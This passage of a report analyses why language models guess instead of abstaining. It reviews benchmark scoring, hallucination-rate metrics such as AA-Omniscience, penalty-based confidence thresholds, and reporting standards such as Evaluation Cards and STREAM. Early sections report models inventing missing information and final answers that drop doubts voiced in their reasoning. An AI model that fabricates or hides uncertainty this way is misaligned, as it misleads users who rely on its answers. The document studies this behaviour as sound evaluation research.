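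One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5. Abstention fell by 24% on average in the reasoning models, even though s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on answerable reasoning questions. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. Their written reasoning sometimes contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

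This result is limited evidence about the effect of rewards because it comes from two pairs of models. Both reasoning models were also trained to imitate worked solutions from stronger models, not directly on right-or-wrong rewards. The drop might come from training on thousands of examples in which every problem has a solution.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more direct test on Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model learned first from example responses, then from preferences between pairs of responses, and finally from right-or-wrong rewards on maths and instruction-following tasks. The first two stages mostly increased abstention, although learning from examples sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The final stage reduced abstention overall. The researchers report consistent results for a larger version of the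 model.

The Tülu comparison is the best evidence in this section that right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, because each training stage started from the model produced by the previous one. But it covers only one training recipe, and the small language model used to identify abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The test also uses questions that nobody could answer as written, so the result may not apply to questions that have an answer the model doesn't know.

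When s1.1 reasoned for longer before answering, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one maths dataset and less often on another. Experiments with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when a prompt described when not to answer, so part of the problem is that models don't abstain unless someone asks them to.

Studies differ on whether larger models abstain more reliably. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more reliably. The two studies used different models and questions, so both findings could be right.

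### How much current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the Artificial Analysis test that penalises wrong answers. The test has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without web search or other tools. They are told in the prompt to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

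A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partial answers and abstentions score zero. Leaving partial answers aside, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. A model that gave only such answers would be unlikely to score below zero.

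Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have placed fourth. All but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions. By the benchmark's own standard, most leading models of late 2025 guessed too much, even when they were told not to.

Two features of the test limit what this implies about everyday use. The test deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, but people may reasonably want more caution from a model giving medical advice than from one helping them brainstorm. Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on many leading models and used the results to make sure the final set was difficult. This probably favoured questions that models confidently get wrong, so the same models should score better on a random sample of facts.

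### What the hallucination rate measures

Stanford HAI's 2026 report states that hallucination rates across 26 top models ranged from 22% to 94% in "a new accuracy benchmark". The range almost certainly comes from AA-Omniscience, to which the chapter devotes a section. A reader could easily take it to mean that one model got 94% of its answers wrong. Jackson and colleagues define the rate differently:

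hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The formula leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered incorrectly. A model with a 94% rate would be wrong on 56% of all questions if it answered 40% correctly, and on 75% if it answered 20% correctly.

The table applies this conversion to four models from the launch results. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, so they are approximate.

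| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Accuracy alone would hide this.

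The hallucination rate can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues call Claude 4.5 Haiku more reliable than similarly accurate models because its rate is low. It did give far fewer wrong answers, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right than GPT-5's. Declining many more questions didn't improve its odds on the rest, probably because it knew fewer of the answers to begin with. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of given answers that were correct (the last column of the table), which neither the accuracy nor the hallucination rate provides.

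The website Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists hallucination rates for some 2026 models: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 57%, gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. That ratio is wrong because the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 for every right answer.

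If these figures are accurate, GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. A user is less likely to get a false answer to a typical question, but slightly more likely to get one to a question the model can't answer correctly, so whether this counts as progress depends on which the user cares about more. The two models ran at different effort settings, so the five-point rise in the rate may not mean much. All three of the 2026 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

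Instructions can greatly change a model's hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, the same formula gives o4-mini a rate of 97% and GPT-5-mini a rate of 25%, although their accuracy differs by only 4.6 points. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure, its rate rose to 98%. Changing the instructions can therefore move a single model across almost the whole range that Stanford HAI reports. The AA-Omniscience prompt asks models to abstain, so its results partly measure how well they follow that request.

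### The cost of abstaining more

A developer can train a model to abstain more, but the model may then give many fewer correct answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer questions using retrieved documents along with their own knowledge. Three of the models were fine-tuned to abstain more, and the paper compares each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. The published figures imply that about 700 of the 1,000 questions were answerable. The table shows two of the three models.

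| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| Same model, trained to abstain | 89.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| Same model, trained to abstain | 89.7% | 24.5% |

Both trained models in the table attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions. The smaller one abstained on 395 of them, and its original version had answered 43.2% of those correctly. Training therefore removed about 171 right answers and at most 224 wrong ones. That change would improve the model's score under AA-Omniscience's scoring but sharply lower its accuracy.

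The trained model's abstentions were only loosely related to which questions it could answer. The original 3B model correctly answered about 57% of the answerable questions that the trained version still attempted, compared with 43% of those it declined. A model that better predicted its own errors would show a much larger difference. Without better predictions, a developer has to choose between too many guesses and too many refusals, and changing how benchmarks treat abstention would only shift the balance between them.

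This trade-off may be less severe for questions that are unanswerable as written. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* describes a method for guiding reasoning models to recognise such questions, which increased abstention while accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same. A model can often detect missing information by reading the question carefully, but it can't check a date it is unsure of that way.

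### Evidence that benchmarks are the cause

Researchers have much less evidence that published benchmarks made models guess more. Ideally, they would take two copies of a model, have one team select versions by accuracy on popular benchmarks and another by a score that penalises errors, and then compare how the two resulting models answer ordinary questions. None of the experiments above did this. Damani et al. and Tan et al. varied the training reward, which a developer can choose without considering any leaderboard.

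Kalai and colleagues' experiments also leave the question open. Their code, published as *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, runs four leading models on the SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining. The results can show that accuracy scores favour guessing and that instructions affect behaviour, but not why the models behaved as they did by default, because the researchers didn't vary the models' training.

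Developers' accounts of their decisions would help show whether benchmarks have made models guess more, particularly if a team had rejected a version because it abstained too often. Kalai and colleagues argue that there is pressure to guess, but they don't document such a case. OpenAI's releases are some evidence against a strong version of the claim that benchmarks increase guessing. According to Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, the company says GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. If so, OpenAI reduced hallucination while most popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

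Competition on benchmarks could plausibly have increased guessing indirectly, through training. Developers who want higher scores on maths and coding tests have reason to train on similar tasks, which usually come with right-or-wrong rewards. Some training data comes from the benchmarks themselves. Big-Math, for example, includes questions from MATH and GSM8K. If right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, as the Tülu comparison suggests, this training could have made models guess more without any developer intending it.

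But developers might use the same rewards even if nobody published a leaderboard. A computer can easily check a maths answer or run a program's tests, so these tasks are convenient for both training and evaluation. Binary benchmarks and binary rewards may occur together because both are easy to automate, so changing the benchmarks wouldn't necessarily change the training.

### Other explanations for guessing

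Pretraining is the best-supported alternative explanation for guessing. Kalai and colleagues' proof supports it, and the models in Damani and colleagues' experiments were highly overconfident before the researchers applied any reward. Later training could have corrected this. Benchmarks may therefore contribute more by giving developers little reason to fix the problem than by creating it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar claim.

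Another possible cause is that people prefer confident answers, so models trained on human ratings learn to sound sure. The evidence for this is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that training on human or AI preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In the Tülu models, preference training mostly increased abstention. People may still reward a confident tone when a model does answer, but these results make it unlikely that preference training is the main reason models answer questions they should decline.

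Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 22% to 94% across models, which is hard to explain by benchmarks alone. If the incentive to guess determined behaviour, developers competing on the same tests should have produced models that guess about equally often. Newer models also don't consistently guess less. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the Omniscience Index than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are newer and generally more capable.

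A shared incentive could still have raised guessing across the industry, even if some developers resisted it more than others. Comparing today's models can't reveal such an effect, because nearly all their developers face the same incentive. Researchers would need to compare developers that differ in how much they care about accuracy benchmarks, or follow the same developers before and after influential tests start to penalise wrong answers. So far, the differences between models show that developers have considerable control over how much their models guess, whatever the benchmarks reward.

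## Proposed changes to scoring and reporting

Some proposals would change how benchmarks score answers, to discourage guessing. Others would change what developers and evaluators publish, or who runs the tests, to make measured progress easier to trust.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence thresholds | Accuracy scores favour guessing |
| Evaluation Cards | Published scores lack the settings and sources that readers need to interpret them |
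| STREAM | Developers leave out details of their safety tests |
| Retirement rules | Saturated or faulty tests stay in use |
| A fixed common set of tests | Developers can pick their best results |
| Private or rotating tests | Models may have seen the questions in training |
| Independent reruns | Developers control the harness |

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a short scoring rule to each question in existing benchmarks. Under this rule, the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points.

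The penalty should make a model break even when its chance of being right is exactly t. If the chance is p, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Setting p to t and the score to zero gives L = t/(1 − t). With that penalty, the average score for answering simplifies to:

(p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining always scores zero, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t.

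| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The September 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint. The correct penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which Kalai and colleagues use in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, a model that answers 64 of 100 questions correctly and 36 wrongly scores 64 − 108 = −44. A model that answers 60 correctly and abstains on the other 40 scores 60. On accuracy alone, the first model would score four points higher.

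The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent rule that is easier to explain: a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t, the threshold. At a 75% threshold, the cautious model gets 90 points (60 for right answers and 30 for abstentions), while the other still gets 64.

Even a very small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had 4.6 points more right answers than GPT-5-mini but 56 points more wrong ones, so any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1, both models would score below zero, though neither was told that wrong answers would be penalized.

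Kalai and colleagues want models to have "behavioural calibration", which means that, at every threshold, a model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. Evaluators can test for this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence figure. If the share of a model's answers that are right is below the threshold, its score is negative, and it would have done better to abstain on every question.

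### Why rescore established tests

Kalai and colleagues want to change popular tests because a separate hallucination test leaves the incentive to guess in place on all the others. A single test can address a habit such as starting too many answers with "Certainly", they argue, because dropping the word hardly affects other scores. Abstaining more, however, lowers a model's accuracy on nearly every popular test.

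They demonstrated this experimentally with a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows each model's score out of 100 without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
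|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raised every score.

The middle column shows that the penalty alone favours the check, even when the rule isn't stated. Stating the rule also lets models adjust their own behaviour. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

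Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps under a stated rule with no penalty. But they used a different version there, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that result shows the value of a second attempt rather than of abstaining.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check, none abstained enough to avoid scoring below zero at either the 75% or the 90% threshold.

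Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

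Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one, but models did this on up to 40% of questions.

To test whether the models failed because they couldn't judge their own chances, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them its probability of being correct, and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so they failed to apply the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves.

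These results may not apply to frontier models, which did respond to the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. But the results show that a high abstention rate can come from the wording of a prompt. Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers.

Training can improve how a model responds to different confidence thresholds. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, studied why an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed. The usual training method compares several attempts at a question and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If the model abstains in half the attempts and is wrong in the other half, the rescaled rewards are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, so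 training does little to make the model treat the thresholds differently.

He and colleagues removed the rescaling and limited the size of the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on randomly chosen thresholds. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Because 81% is below 90%, the model was still answering too often, on average, at the highest threshold.

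Such training may stop working when the wording of the prompt changes. In a separate experiment, Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to follow two thresholds, and the model stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. If every benchmark used the same sentence to explain its scoring, developers could train for that sentence. Evaluators could vary the wording to check for this.

### Objections to rescoring

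Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can determine which model ranks higher. In the AA-Omniscience launch results, GPT-5 answered roughly 39% of questions correctly and 49% incorrectly, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered roughly 16% correctly and 22% incorrectly. A threshold of 40% would put GPT-5 ahead, but one of 50% would put Haiku ahead. Kalai and colleagues argue that an arbitrary threshold is acceptable if the model is given it, because one model can then be best at every threshold by adjusting its behaviour. Evaluators can also publish results for several thresholds.

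Scoring can also average over all thresholds, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for training. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and is scored as if it answered at every threshold up to q and abstained at higher ones. With equal weight on each threshold, this gives the same Brier-based reward that Damani and colleagues used. Averaging avoids the need to choose a threshold, but the model has to state a confidence with every answer.

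Models might also learn to abstain too often. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, which is higher than any of the four frontier models scored at the 75% threshold. But zero is a low score for a model that can answer many of the questions correctly. Publishing the share of questions answered would show whether a model abstains too often. Including a 0% threshold would also help, since a model gains nothing by abstaining there.

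Users may prefer a model that always answers, even if some answers are wrong. Stated thresholds partly meet this objection, because a developer could set a different threshold for each use. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow thresholds perfectly on a test and still guess when none is stated. Evaluators would need to test for that separately, with no scoring rule in the prompt.

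Rescored results would also be hard to compare with old ones. Evaluators could keep publishing accuracy at a threshold of 0%, but that wouldn't always match the old score. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt included an instruction to guess if unsure, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 71%. To continue the old series, evaluators would also have to run the original prompt, which would add to the cost. That cost is modest for short questions, since Kalai and colleagues' whole experiment cost about $2,800, but it would be higher for agent benchmarks because their tasks are longer.

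Faulty answer keys may be a more serious problem. Suppose a model answers everything correctly on a test where 2% of the keys are wrong. Its measured accuracy would be 98%, but its score would be 92 with a penalty of 3 and 80 with a penalty of 9. On SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the problems, scores with a high penalty could mostly reflect those faults. Benchmark operators would need to correct their tests before adding large penalties.

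Rescoring would also have to be adapted for coding tests. Kalai and colleagues name SWE-bench as a candidate for rescoring, but its tests check only the code. To reward honest reports of failure, the harness would have to let an agent declare that it hadn't solved the problem and score that declaration above a failed patch.

### Who has adopted penalised scoring

Kalai and colleagues cite a simple form of this kind of scoring from Anthropic's early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its "net score" subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%. They suggest stating the rule in the prompt.

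OpenAI appears to have published error rates before the proposal came out. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as the source of o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA. Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3, though it may report error rates in its longer documents.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index that includes AA-Omniscience. The test belongs to one of four equally weighted categories, so it can count for at most 25% of a model's score.

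The audit of ten popular benchmarks can't show whether any of them has changed its scoring since June 2025. The researchers looked at the leaderboards that month, although the *Nature* version came out in April 2026.

Researchers can apply penalties to a benchmark without involving its operator. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) did this with GPQA Diamond, using several penalties and an option to abstain. He and colleagues ran their model on GPQA and MMLU-Pro with stated thresholds. These experiments show that rescoring is practical, but developers have little reason to respond until a prominent leaderboard or index uses the new scores.

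### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues developed Evaluation Cards to show readers who ran a test and how, which rescoring wouldn't do. The cards combine records about models, benchmarks and individual runs.

Each score has a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. For example, if GPT-5 is said to have scored 0.994 on "MATH", the path shows that the score is accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. A reader can then see that the score isn't comparable with one on the full MATH benchmark.

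The cards also flag four things:

- whether settings needed to repeat the run are missing
- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or someone else reported the score
- whether different sources used different setups or got different results

Software fills in most of a card from existing databases, so developers don't have to complete another form. This makes the system easy to adopt, and it already covers results from 30 organisations. But it can't recover information that nobody published. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6%. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the databases don't cover.

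Evaluation Cards can show gaps in reporting, but they can't force a developer to fill them. They also can't reveal results that a developer chose not to publish.

### STREAM as a reporting standard

STREAM recommends more detailed reporting on a narrower subject, benchmark tests of chemical and biological misuse. Reed and colleagues summarise its 28 criteria, which fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
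|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger being tested, and what results would indicate or rule it out |
| Test design and grading | The number of questions, how they are scored, and how graders were checked |
| Running the model | The exact version, active safeguards, and methods used to get its best performance |
| Model results | Averages, uncertainty, and the number of runs |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the people were recruited, or a reason for having none |
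| Interpretation | Overall conclusions, what would disprove them, and any notable disagreements |

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test, because some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people has different requirements from one graded by a model. For each criterion, a report can earn partial credit for the minimum information or full credit for more. A developer that withholds details for security reasons can still earn credit if a third party confirms them.

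Many of the criteria would be easy to meet. A developer can copy the number of questions from the benchmark's original paper, and it already knows how many times it ran the test. Recruiting experts for a human comparison is much more expensive. Deciding in advance what result would disprove a safety conclusion may also be harder, because it limits what the developer can say later.

STREAM doesn't require developers to use the same tests, so a developer could meet every criterion and still publish a score that readers can't compare with a competitor's. It also doesn't cover red teaming or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Reed and colleagues' assessment of three earlier model cards provides a baseline for measuring adoption but doesn't show that developers have adopted STREAM.

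Several of the criteria would be just as useful for ordinary capability tests. If release announcements gave the uncertainty and number of runs for each score, readers could see which leads were too small to matter.

### Retirement rules, common tests and reruns

Organisations currently retire benchmarks one at a time. Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro five months after endorsing it. Evaluation Cards have a field for marking a benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded, but filling it in is voluntary.

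A rule set in advance could make decisions about retiring tests more consistent. For example, the maintainers of an index could agree to drop a test once the best models' scores were too close to separate, or once an audit found more than a certain share of faulty questions. This would make it harder for a developer to drop a test just because its new model did badly. But retiring a test would interrupt long-run charts, so evaluators would need to run the old and new tests side by side for a while. Developers could also still choose which of the remaining tests to report.

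Requiring all developers to report the same tests, chosen beforehand, would address selective reporting more directly. Lucky gains and losses would then cancel out on average. But a fixed set would give developers a stronger reason to train for those tests, and it might leave out the subjects, languages and safety questions that popular tests already cover poorly.

Private or rotating questions reduce the risk of contamination in a common set. If the questions are private, outsiders have to rely on the operator to find errors, and an evaluator testing a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Rotating questions can be published after use, but someone has to keep writing new ones, and one year's set may be harder than the next. Running some older models on each new set would help separate a change in difficulty from a change in ability. Neither approach prevents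 developers from training on similar questions.

Independent reruns address differences in harnesses, and they can catch errors and exaggeration in developers' reports. They can't detect contamination or correct a faulty answer key. The main obstacle is cost, because most published scores come from a single source and would need rerunning. Rerunning all of them would also be mostly pointless. After each major announcement, evaluators could instead rerun a random sample of its scores. Developers wouldn't know which scores would be checked, so even a small sample would give them a reason to report all of them carefully.
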